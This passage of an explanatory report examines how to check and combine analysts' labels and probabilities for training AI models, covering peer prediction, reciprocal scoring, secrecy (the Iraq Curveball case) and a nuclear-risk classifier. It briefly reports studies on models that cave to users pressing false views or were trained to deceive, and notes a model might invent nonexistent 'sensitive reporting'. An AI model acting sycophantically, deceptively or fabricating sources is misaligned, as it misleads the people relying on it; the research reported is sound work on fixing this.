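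To see why the method works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If 60% actually do, that is lower than predicted, so "no" is correct even though most people said yes.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on the state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

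Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had earlier used the same idea to score individuals. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The usual form of the score is:

score = ln(actual share for her answer / predicted share) + Σ actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

The "predicted share" in the first part is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and the sum in the second part runs over all possible answers. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and its highest possible value is zero. Suppose ten analysts judge the valley site, and each predicts that 80% of the group will say it is a depot, but only six of them say so.

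| | "Depot" | "Not a depot" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 80% | 20% |
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |
| Score for the answer | −0.29 | +0.69 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total for each analyst | −0.39 | +0.59 |

In a large group that shares the same background assumptions, an analyst who expects the others to be truthful gets her best expected score by being truthful too. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

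This is good evidence about honesty, but an honest analyst can still be wrong. If a decoy fools all ten, no comparison among them will reveal it. Group size is another problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists the need for a large pool of respondents as a major drawback. With only three qualified analysts, one careless click moves the actual share by 33 points and could make the wrong answer surprisingly popular. Versions for small groups exist, but they don't catch errors that all the analysts share.

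When many people answer many questions, peer scores can help identify accurate forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five peer scoring methods on 14 sets of human forecasts. They averaged the answers of the forecasters with the best scores, without using any outcomes. These averages were more accurate than the results of four existing methods that also don't need outcomes, and the choice among the five scoring methods made no significant difference.

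Researchers have also used these scores to train AI models, though with the models' own answers rather than analysts'. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum score as the reward for training a model, treating several of its answers to the same question as the group. The model had been giving in to users who pressed a false view. After training, it changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

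Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, rewarded one model's answer according to how much it helped a second model predict a third model's answer. This restored most of the truthfulness that the first model had lost when it was previously trained to deceive, even when the second model was about sixty times smaller. Their basic proof assumes that everyone shares the same prior beliefs. They call this assumption unrealistic, and show that a large and varied group can partly make up for differences in those beliefs.

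Both methods can bring out what a model already knows, but they can't correct a false belief that it holds consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers took nine questions that one model had answered wrongly and asked it each one three more times. On four of the nine, it repeated the error every time. Using different models doesn't fully solve this. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four chemistry and physics problems, from a set of 198 science problems, on which every model on a panel made the same mistake because they all relied on the same convention or assumption.

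### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler method is to divide good forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close her forecast is to the other group's median. Since she expects the others to look for the truth, her best strategy is usually to do the same.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the predictions closest to the real outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those closest to the predictions of a panel of proven forecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations. Lower values mean more accurate predictions.

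| Basis for the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Forecasters' central estimates were as good when they tried to predict the panel's answer as when they tried to predict the truth. Their estimates of the whole range were slightly worse, which matters if a developer wants to know how uncertain a forecaster is. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of proven forecasters estimate how various policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, a question that outcomes alone can't settle.

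The experiment used public information. If some evidence were secret, an analyst who had read an intercept about warheads would have a reason to ignore it when predicting the other team's forecast, because people who hadn't seen it would give a lower probability. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But enlarging the other team doesn't help if nobody on it is cleared to see the intercept.

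People could also coordinate on a lazy answer. If three forecasters all enter zero, each gets a perfect score and none can gain by changing her answer. The researchers suggest including people known to work hard, so that the others expect a careful forecast. For a question as narrow as the one about the valley, there may be nobody with a proven record to put on the panel.

### Quality of reasoning

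Reviewers can use the tradecraft standards to grade a report's sourcing and logic on the day it appears, without knowing whether its judgments were right. These grades are useful in themselves, since a commander needs to know which claims rest on a single source. Developers might also hope that a well-reasoned report is more likely to be right.

None of the studies described so far compared marks for reasoning with accuracy, so they don't establish that higher marks go with more accurate judgments. The Melbourne and London experiments measured agreement, and the Canadian studies measured accuracy. The experiment on competing hypotheses gives some reason to doubt the link, because the method improved analysts' judgment of the evidence but not their probabilities.

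There is some evidence for judging analysis by its process when the truth is unavailable. In the ten-month tournament, forecasters who were accountable for following a good process did better. But that experiment tested accountability, not the tradecraft standards. Lehner and colleagues warn that experts in other complex fields who rely only on critical review often learn lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

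Researchers could test whether bad reasoning predicts error by having reviewers who don't know the outcomes grade the reasoning in old reports whose forecasts have already been scored. They would need many reports, because only about 6% of the Canadian forecasts, or roughly 90, were on the wrong side of 50%.

### When the answer key is uncertain

Developers often test a model by treating the experts' majority answer as correct. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when the experts disagree, this can give an expert and a random guesser similar scores. Suppose analysts split three to two on every site. A new analyst with the same skill should match the majority about 60% of the time, and someone tossing a coin should match it 50% of the time. If nine in ten analysts agreed on each site, the new analyst would score about 90% and the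 coin would still score 50%.

They tested this with 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists and several AI models labelled the same images. The table shows how often their labels matched those of the majority of the first five on whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube. The model in the table is Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced.

| Radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
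|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The radiologists were 26 points ahead on cases where the labels in the answer key all agreed, but only five points ahead where the labels disagreed most. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several labels for each case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

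That is good advice for analysts' labels too, but if all five analysts mistake a decoy for a launcher, the test will penalise a model that recognises the decoy. When the analysts are divided, the test also penalises one who disagrees because she has read the crucial report.

Alternatively, a developer can keep the disagreement and score the model against the whole distribution of answers. If *p*ₖ is the share of analysts who choose answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it, one suitable score is

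Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)²

Suppose 60% of analysts say the site is a depot, 30% an ammunition store and 10% a mine's explosives store. One model gives those same probabilities, and another gives a depot 100%. Both models favour the majority answer, so both would pass an ordinary test. Scored against the analysts' distribution, the first has an error of zero and the second an error of 0.26.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that scoring against the distribution of experts' answers can't separate experts from guessers on divided cases either. They are mostly right, because if analysts split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, an uninformed model that answers 50% misses the split by only ten points. A sample of five analysts will typically miss it by 22 points through chance alone, so a developer would need many cases to tell experts from guessers. But this scoring does catch a model that is 99% sure when the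 experts are divided, which an answer key based on the majority view would miss.

Analysts' combined judgment is a better stand-in for the truth when they give probabilities than when they vote. If five analysts each think there is a 60% chance that a site is a depot, all five will vote "depot", and the votes will look like certainty.

### Which proxy suits which feedback

The four kinds of feedback need different checks. For rubric scores and preferences, a developer can test reviewers by planting a flaw in a sound report, such as a claim credited to the wrong source. A careful reviewer should score the flawed version lower, or prefer the original. Reviewers could also predict one another's scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes similar methods for judging how insightful an explanation is.

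| Feedback | Most suitable proxy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | hidden test images with known answers | errors on disguised or unfamiliar objects |
| Probabilities | coherence for every answer, old cases for accuracy, and peer or reciprocal scoring if the group is large | errors that the whole group shares |
| Rubric scores | reports with planted flaws, and marks from a separate panel | whether high marks go with accurate judgments |
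| Preferences | pairs of drafts in which one has a planted flaw | differences in what raters value |

The stand-in for the truth is weakest when analysts say which of two drafts they prefer, because planting a flaw in one draft tests only whether they notice mistakes. If both drafts are sound but one is quicker to raise an alarm, there may be no right answer, and the developer has to choose whose preferences the model should follow.

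A small office that is assessing probabilities should start by checking whether they are coherent, which it can do even with one analyst. It should then spend its limited time on old cases, including some in which an enemy successfully hid or faked the evidence.

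## What does secrecy do to the checking of labels?

An old case makes a good test because anyone with the file can see what the analysts knew. In a current case, most people who could otherwise check a label are not allowed to read the evidence behind it.

Suppose an agency intercepts a message about warheads in the valley and puts it in a compartment with 20 named readers. Here is what could happen to the labels for the site:

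1. An analyst on the list combines the intercept with the satellite images and gives a 90% chance that the site is a missile depot.
2. A colleague who isn't on the list judges the site from the images alone and answers 60%.
3. A reviewer, who isn't on the list either, sees that the two numbers differ but can't see why.
4. The developer stores the images and both labels. The intercept stays in the compartment, along with the first analyst's notes on how she used it.
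5. A year later the agency learns that the message was a hoax and withdraws it. Unless somebody recorded that the 90% depended on it, the label stays in the training set.

The label may also be secret, because a confident answer about an ambiguous site reveals that somebody has good evidence. The agency might then keep the label out of the training set.

### When the reviewer sees less than the rater

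A reviewer who can't read the intercept can still check whether the analyst's probabilities add up and whether her stated reasons make sense. But he can't tell whether her confidence comes from strong secret evidence or from overestimating what she knows. He may discard the most valuable information anyone has about the site if he lowers her label, but accepting every label that cites secret evidence would mean not reviewing those labels at all.

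The best-documented example is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, had full access to the files, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) reconstructs the errors. Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The foreign intelligence service handling him wouldn't let American officers question him. It passed his claims to a branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent them out in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch saw its job as passing reports on, and left the analysts who read them to judge whether Curveball was believable.

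The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but information about the man himself went through separate channels. By early 2001, the CIA's operations staff were hearing that he was "out of control" and that the foreign service couldn't find him. They shared this with the CIA's own analysts of Iraqi biological weapons, but not with analysts at other agencies. Readers of the Estimate knew even less. It attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, although the other three had supplied only one report each, and the DIA had already issued a notice that one of those three was a fabricator.

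The operations staff lacked information too. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service told the Commission that the service's representative had warned him Curveball might be a fabricator. He had thought this "no big deal" because he didn't know how much of the case depended on Curveball. At a meeting in December 2002, one of his officers argued against relying on Curveball and an analyst defended him. The officer said the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The analyst questioned whether the officer knew Curveball's reports well enough to judge them. The official who called the meeting deferred to the analyst, whose judgment the meeting was supposed to test.

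A reviewer of training labels would need both kinds of information: how doubtful a source is, and how many labels depend on it.

### When two raters see different evidence

When two analysts have read different reports, the right way to combine their answers depends on how much their evidence overlaps, but the compartment hides that overlap.

Secrecy can also make analysts' agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. For most CIA reports from human sources, analysts couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. Two analysts could read different reports, reach the same conclusion, and not know that both had relied on Curveball. Foreign services also shared reports without identifying the sources, which the Commission considers one reason Western agencies seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

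A source can even affect answers to questions he never discussed. A senior analyst of chemical weapons said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's claims about biological weapons changed their minds, because a country hiding one kind of weapon seemed likely to be hiding the other. If they had been labelling data, someone checking a list of the reports on chemical weapons would not have seen his influence.

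The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how specialists can go wrong when they lack one another's evidence. In 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were poor material for rockets. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had used in its 81-millimetre rockets in 1996.

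The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. The Army's two main rocket analysts told the Commission that they had not received the department's reports and had no access to information from the international nuclear inspectors. The Commission thought they should have looked harder. If so, the problem was partly poor research as well as restricted access. The CIA treated the analysts' opinion as expert confirmation, although they had not seen the crucial measurements.

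A majority vote among the agencies would have produced the wrong label. When they met to agree on the Estimate, the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and NGA all took the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Investigators found after the war that the dissenters were right.

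But a developer could not have avoided the error just by trusting specialists, because the Army's rocket experts were specialists too. The Energy Department was also wrong on the larger question. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger based on forged documents. One of its analysts admitted to the Commission that the department had not wanted to deny the programme's existence just before a war.

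### How much of the Iraq error came from secrecy

Wider access might not have prevented the mistake. The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw many of the warnings about Curveball and still believed him. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly used, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Commission thought the main problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

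The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Cirincione (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that the Commission blamed the people who supplied the intelligence and treated the leaders who used it as victims. He pointed to evidence in the Commission's own report that the CIA had removed two analysts from their positions after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) describes how officials first spoke as if nobody disagreed about the tubes, then tried to discredit the dissenting analysis once it became public. People who review labels may therefore need job protection as well as access.

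The case is limited evidence about training data. The analysts were writing reports, and nobody trained a model on their judgments. Investigators studied the Estimate because it was wrong, so it can't show how often restricted review lets errors through. The case also lacks a comparison with a similar estimate that fully informed outsiders reviewed. It does show in detail how a label can lose the record of its source and mislead a reviewer as a result.

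### When the model sees less than the rater

An analyst's label can be right given her evidence but wrong for a model that receives only part of that evidence. Suppose 100 sites look the same from above, and 30 of them are missile depots. The agency has intercepts about 20 of the sites, and 18 of those are depots. Of the remaining 80, 12 are depots. The analyst's labels are perfectly calibrated if she gives each of the 20 sites a 90% chance of being a depot and each of the other 80 a 15% chance.

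The model sees only the images, which can't distinguish one site from another. If it trains on all 100 labels with squared error, it learns their average:

(20 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.30

That is the best possible answer from the images alone. The missing intercepts make the model less informative than the analyst, but not overconfident.

If the developer trains only on the 20 sites with intercepts, the model wrongly learns to answer 90% for every site that looks like them. This selection could easily happen, because analysts write more about sites they have good evidence on, and developers may discard uncertain labels.

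| Training set | Model's answer | Brier score on 100 new sites |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 sites | 30% | 0.21 |
| Only the 20 with intercepts | 90% | 0.57 |

The scores assume that 30% of the new sites are depots. Answering 50% every time takes no knowledge of the sites and would score 0.25, which is much better than the second model. The developer would not discover this with an ordinary test that sets aside some of the 20 labels, because the model's answers would match those labels perfectly.

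A model that writes reports can have this problem even with a complete training set. The analyst's paragraphs are confident for 20 sites and cautious for 80, and nothing in the images explains the difference. A model trained to imitate those paragraphs may write a confident one for a new site about one time in five. It might even mention "sensitive reporting" that doesn't exist, because that phrase appeared in its training data.

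The developer could ask the analyst for two probabilities, one based on all her evidence and one based only on what the model will see. But people find it hard to ignore what they know, so it would be safer to get the second from an analyst who has never read the intercept. The gap between the two numbers would be sensitive, since a large gap would reveal that secret evidence exists.

### Bringing the model to the secrets

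The model could instead receive the same secret evidence as the analyst. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Models were already answering questions in classified settings, but they weren't learning from the material. A US defence official expected such training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks.

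According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Company staff would see classified data only in rare cases and with clearance.

The Pentagon would own the data, but neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports who would own the trained copies. Owning the data would not settle this, because each copy would combine a company's commercial model with what it had learned from government secrets. The company couldn't freely take the copy away, and the Pentagon might need the company's permission to give it to another supplier.

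Public reports since then are about running models, and they give no evidence that training on classified data has begun. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies lacked adequate facilities for the newest chips and ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan that would add capacity in accredited secure data centres. The version of ChatGPT that the military received in August is for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). In September, a senior Pentagon official said that the move from Anthropic's models to other companies' on classified systems was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

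Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a single model used by the whole department could give staff information they weren't cleared to see. A filing system can check a reader's name before opening a document, but a trained model has no separate document to lock, because training spreads what the model learns across numbers that also store everything else.

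The Pentagon could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but ten compartments allow 1,024 possible combinations, and most would have few labels to train on. It could instead keep the secrets out of the training data and give the model only documents that the current user may see. This preserves the access check, but the model would not be trained to weigh the kinds of evidence found only in compartments.

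Training on secrets would also make mistakes harder to undo. The CIA and the DIA could recall Curveball's reports once they accepted that he had invented them. If a model had learned from those reports, its developers would have had to find every affected example and probably retrain the model from an earlier copy.

### Bringing a safe summary to the model

In 2025, Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a model that sorts chatbot conversations into harmless ones and ones that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Neither organization could give the other its data, because some of the NNSA's knowledge of what is dangerous is classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy.

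Anthropic says NNSA staff worked around this by testing its models in a secure environment for a year, then writing a list of warning signs that they could legally share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. It also used example prompts from the NNSA to generate a larger set of invented ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic repeatedly refined the classifier.

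In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. These figures reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. If that share is *h*, the only errors are the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

*h* × 0.052 = 0.038

and *h* is about 73%. In a set of 300, only about 80 prompts would be harmless. Getting no false alarms in 80 attempts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, using the usual 95% limit.

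Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

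The test also can't show whether the list of warning signs is complete. If one route to a weapon depends on a fact too secret to share, the list will omit that fact, and the prompts may too. The classifier could then get a perfect score while missing that route. If a prompt came close to the secret by chance, an NNSA expert might notice, but correcting the prompt's label would reveal to Anthropic that the detail was important.

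Anthropic doesn't report how often two experts agreed on the same prompt, or whether the final figures came from prompts it hadn't used to refine the classifier. The NNSA both supplied the warning signs and checked the results, so the test would miss any error in the agency's view of what is dangerous. The classifier correctly flagged prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing the company's models for other reasons and didn't know it was running. This is useful independent evidence, though Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were.

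The method suits tasks in which people can write new examples with known answers. It would be harder to apply to the valley, because nobody can invent a satellite image and be sure it shows what a real enemy would build.

### Ways to review restricted labels

An office can have two analysts inside the compartment label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Doing this for a random fifth of cases requires only 20% more labels and shows how noisy the labels are. But the access list may have too few people to produce reliable scores. Two analysts who trust the same bad source will also agree. Two who believed Curveball could have labelled his claims separately and both called them credible.

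Cleared reviewers from another agency are less likely to share the office's assumptions. They should see the original evidence and have the authority to hold back a label, which the CIA officer who doubted Curveball's claims did not have over those claims. However, clearing reviewers takes time, and people who know enough about missile depots to check the labels may already work with the analysts they would review.

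When outsiders can't see the evidence, someone inside the compartment can write a sanitised summary for them, but its wording can mislead. The 2002 Estimate called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought he was reliable. A better summary would say how many people supplied the information, whether anyone had questioned them directly, and what doubts remained. Adding detail makes the summary more useful, but it also makes the source easier for an enemy to identify.

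Provenance tags can carry some of this information automatically. The agency gives each source a random code and attaches it to every report and label that depends on that source. A reviewer can then see that 100 reports have the same code without learning whose it is. If the source proves false, the developer can find the affected labels. The DIA had no such system when it issued its notice about the other fabricator in May 2002, and it didn't recall his report. Analysts began using the report again that July, and it reached both the Estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

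Tags would miss some connections. Foreign services may not reveal that their reports came from the same person, and an analyst may not realise that a claim about biological weapons has influenced her view of chemical ones. A tag could also expose a source if it appeared only on reports about a single laboratory.

The office can also store each label with a list of what the analyst had seen, then score it again when the truth comes out. This checks the original judgment rather than a later memory of it. Rescoring may take years, and it depends on the agency being willing to admit mistakes. Some CIA analysts had concluded by the end of October 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator, but the agency didn't formally recall his reports until May 2004. By March 2005, its analysts agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the agency still hadn't published a new assessment of them.

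### How widely to share the evidence

Every extra reader increases the risk of exposure. If each one independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a secret in a given year, the risk is about 2% with 20 readers and 39% with 500. A CIA message before Powell's speech warned that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him. Leaks also reduce the evidence available for future labels, because an enemy that learns an agency is reading its messages can change how it sends them. Foreign services refused to identify sources in at least two of the Iraq cases because they feared American leaks.

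Too much secrecy also does harm, and the Iraq Estimate is an extreme example. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on a memo in which the Pentagon calls outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information "endangering" to its mission. A pilot programme will use AI to help manage the process. Faster declassification could give developers more old cases to test models on. But a model that helps decide what is secret would need labels from people who know the secrets, and those labels would be just as hard for outsiders to check.

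The case for sharing more widely is strongest for facts about the evidence, rather than the evidence itself. An agency could have told every reader of the Estimate that one man had supplied nearly all the reports on mobile factories and that American officers had never been able to question him. This would have put his family at far less risk than releasing his name. For the site in the valley, a reviewer could learn that the 90% depends on a single unconfirmed report without learning that it was an intercept or what the message said.

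## How should conflicting probabilities be combined?

Suppose two analysts start with even odds that a site is a missile depot. Each then finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up at a depot as at any other site, so each reports 75%. If they found independent pieces of evidence, such as an intercepted message and a photograph of a crane, the odds should triple twice, to 9 to 1, or 90%. If both relied on the same message, the odds should triple only once, to 3 to 1, or 75%. Averaging their reports gives 75% in both cases, which is too low when the evidence is independent.

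No formula that uses only the two numbers can be right both times, because the numbers are the same. A developer also needs to know their provenance. With that, the correct combination is:

combined odds = (first analyst's odds × second analyst's odds) / shared odds

The shared odds are the odds either analyst would give based on their shared evidence alone, including how common depots are. Dividing by these odds stops that evidence from being counted twice. The formula assumes that the analysts' private clues are independent once we know what the site is. In every row of the table, both analysts report 75%.

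| Probability on the shared evidence alone | Effect of each analyst's private evidence on the odds | Correct combination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | triples them | 90% |
| 67% | raises them by half | 82% |
| 75% | none | 75% |
| 90% | cuts them to a third | 50% |

In the last row, both analysts have read a strong report that supports 90%, and each has separately found a reason to doubt it. Together, the two reasons lower the probability to 50%, although neither analyst's estimate was below 75%.

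### Four formulas

The simplest method is to average the *N* probabilities:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*

Averaging the analysts' probabilities makes sense when they have read the same evidence and made independent errors in judging it, because those errors tend to cancel out. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied many methods to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging can't add up separate pieces of evidence. The result always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, and if the analysts know different things, it is too close to 50% even when each of them is perfectly calibrated.

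A second method averages the logarithms of the odds, then converts the result back to a probability:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)), and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*L*)

Analysts' probabilities can be combined by averaging their log-odds because evidence multiplies odds, and so adds to their logarithms. Moving from 98% to 99% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 67%. Averaging log-odds gives the two moves equal weight, whereas a simple average barely changes with the first. According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025), averaging probabilities is better suited to redundant information, and averaging log-odds (logarithmic pooling) to independent sources. But one rash answer can dominate the log-odds average. If two analysts say 60% and a third says 0.1%, the simple average is 40% and the log-odds average is 12%. A single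 answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the other analysts say.

Neither average gets above 75% when both analysts say 75%. Extremising does, by pushing the average towards 0 or 100%. The usual formula is the one that Mandel and Barnes used to correct timid forecasts, which raises the odds to a power *a*, but here it corrects the group's average:

combined odds = (average odds)ᵃ

If two analysts' odds average 3 to 1, an exponent of *a* = 2 changes the average to 9 to 1, which is correct if their evidence is independent. Setting *a* = 1 leaves it at 3 to 1, which is correct if they have the same evidence. Choosing the exponent therefore means guessing how much their evidence overlaps.

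The table compares these methods for two pairs of answers. In the second pair, the analyst who says 90% has seen both the intercept and the satellite images, and the one who says 60% has seen only the images.

| | 75% and 75% | 90% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 75% | 75% |
| Log-odds average | 75% | 79% |
| Log-odds average, extremised with *a* = 2 | 90% | 93% |
| Correct if the evidence is independent | 90% | 93% |
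| Correct if one analyst has seen everything the other has | 75% | 90% |

For the second pair, the right answer is simply the better-informed analyst's 90%. Both averages dilute it, and extremising counts the images twice.

Extremising can cause large errors when analysts unknowingly share a source. If three analysts each say 75% because of the same fabricated report, extremising with *a* = 3 produces 96%. It can also push in the wrong direction, because it moves answers away from 50% when it should move them away from the base rate. Suppose only 10% of such sites are depots, and two analysts with independent evidence each say 25%. Both have found reasons to raise the probability, and the correct combination is 50%. Extremising with *a* = 2 instead produces 10%, which is the base rate.

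### The partial-information model

Developers usually choose the exponent by trying several values on questions whose outcomes they know. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, replaced this trial and error with a theory of why averages are too close to 50%. They treat all the information bearing on a question as a pool of tiny pieces, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that sum.

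In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a share *δ* of the pool, and any two have a fraction *λ* of their information in common. The *N* forecasters are then worth only *n* independent ones:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*)

Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so that Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the curve. The combined forecast is:

*p* = Φ(*α* × average of Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢ)), where *α* = *n*√(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *nδ*)

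If all the information is shared, *n* and *α* are both 1 and the formula only averages. As the overlap shrinks, *α* grows. For two analysts who each say 75% and each see 30% of the pool, the combined probability is 75% with complete overlap, 83% with half, and 96% with none. The last figure is higher than the 90% in the opening example because this model assumes the two analysts together hold 60% of everything that decides the question, which leaves less that could overturn their view.

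Satopää and his co-authors prove that if forecasters have different amounts of information, moving their combined forecast slightly closer to 0% or 100% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The proof assumes that each forecaster is calibrated and that the event had a prior probability of 50%. The first assumption is far from true of Friedman's officials, who were right 57% of the time when they said 90%. The second is also untrue of many intelligence questions, such as whether a government will fall this year.

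The model estimates *δ* and *λ* from the forecasts themselves. It treats answers far from 50% as a sign that forecasters are well informed, and similar answers as a sign that they share information. This is clever but risky with a small panel. If two analysts both answered 75%, the model would estimate that their information overlapped completely and return 75%, even if they had read entirely different files.

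The researchers tested it on 123 world events, using forecasts from 44 people chosen for an elite group because of their accuracy the year before. About 24 of them forecast each event.

| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.132 |
| Log-odds average | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The best formula beat the worst by 0.009. By comparison, answering 75% in the opening example when the evidence warrants 90% adds (0.90 − 0.75)², or about 0.023, to the expected Brier score. This is only one invented case, but it suggests that a developer with limited time should find out what each analyst read before comparing formulas.

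Under the model, combined probabilities need little extremising when analysts work closely together and more when they have separate sources. In the Curveball case, analysts in different agencies and countries were relying on the same man, so an organisation chart is not a reliable guide to whether analysts have separate sources.

### Asking about the overlap

A developer who doesn't know how the evidence overlaps can ask the analysts a second question. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which every expert sees one shared signal and one private signal, and they must estimate the sum of all the signals. Suppose the shared evidence suggests that a depot holds ten more missiles than usual. One analyst's private evidence adds five and another's subtracts three, so they report 15 and 7 more than usual. The average is 11, but the correct total is 10 + 5 − 3 = 12.

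If the developer asks the first analyst to predict the second one's report, she answers 10, because she knows the shared evidence and has no reason to expect the second analyst's private evidence to push the estimate up or down. Her prediction therefore reflects only the shared evidence, and the developer can subtract it from her own report to find what her private evidence contributed. The gain over averaging is small with two analysts but grows with the size of the panel, because averaging divides each private contribution by the number of analysts, when the contributions should be added together.

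Frongillo and colleagues report that, in the worst case, no formula that uses only the experts' forecasts does much better than following a randomly chosen expert. In their more general model, asking each expert one well-chosen question is enough to recover everything, and asking half as many questions removes half of the worst-case error. Other researchers look for rules that limit the error when the overlap is unknown, although *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) points out that the resulting number may not be a belief anyone could rationally hold on the evidence.

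These results assume that all the experts know how likely every signal is and can reason correctly about what their colleagues will think. Real analysts may not know which compartments their colleagues can read. Even so, asking an analyst "What do you expect your colleague to say, and why might she differ?" takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to reveal a source.

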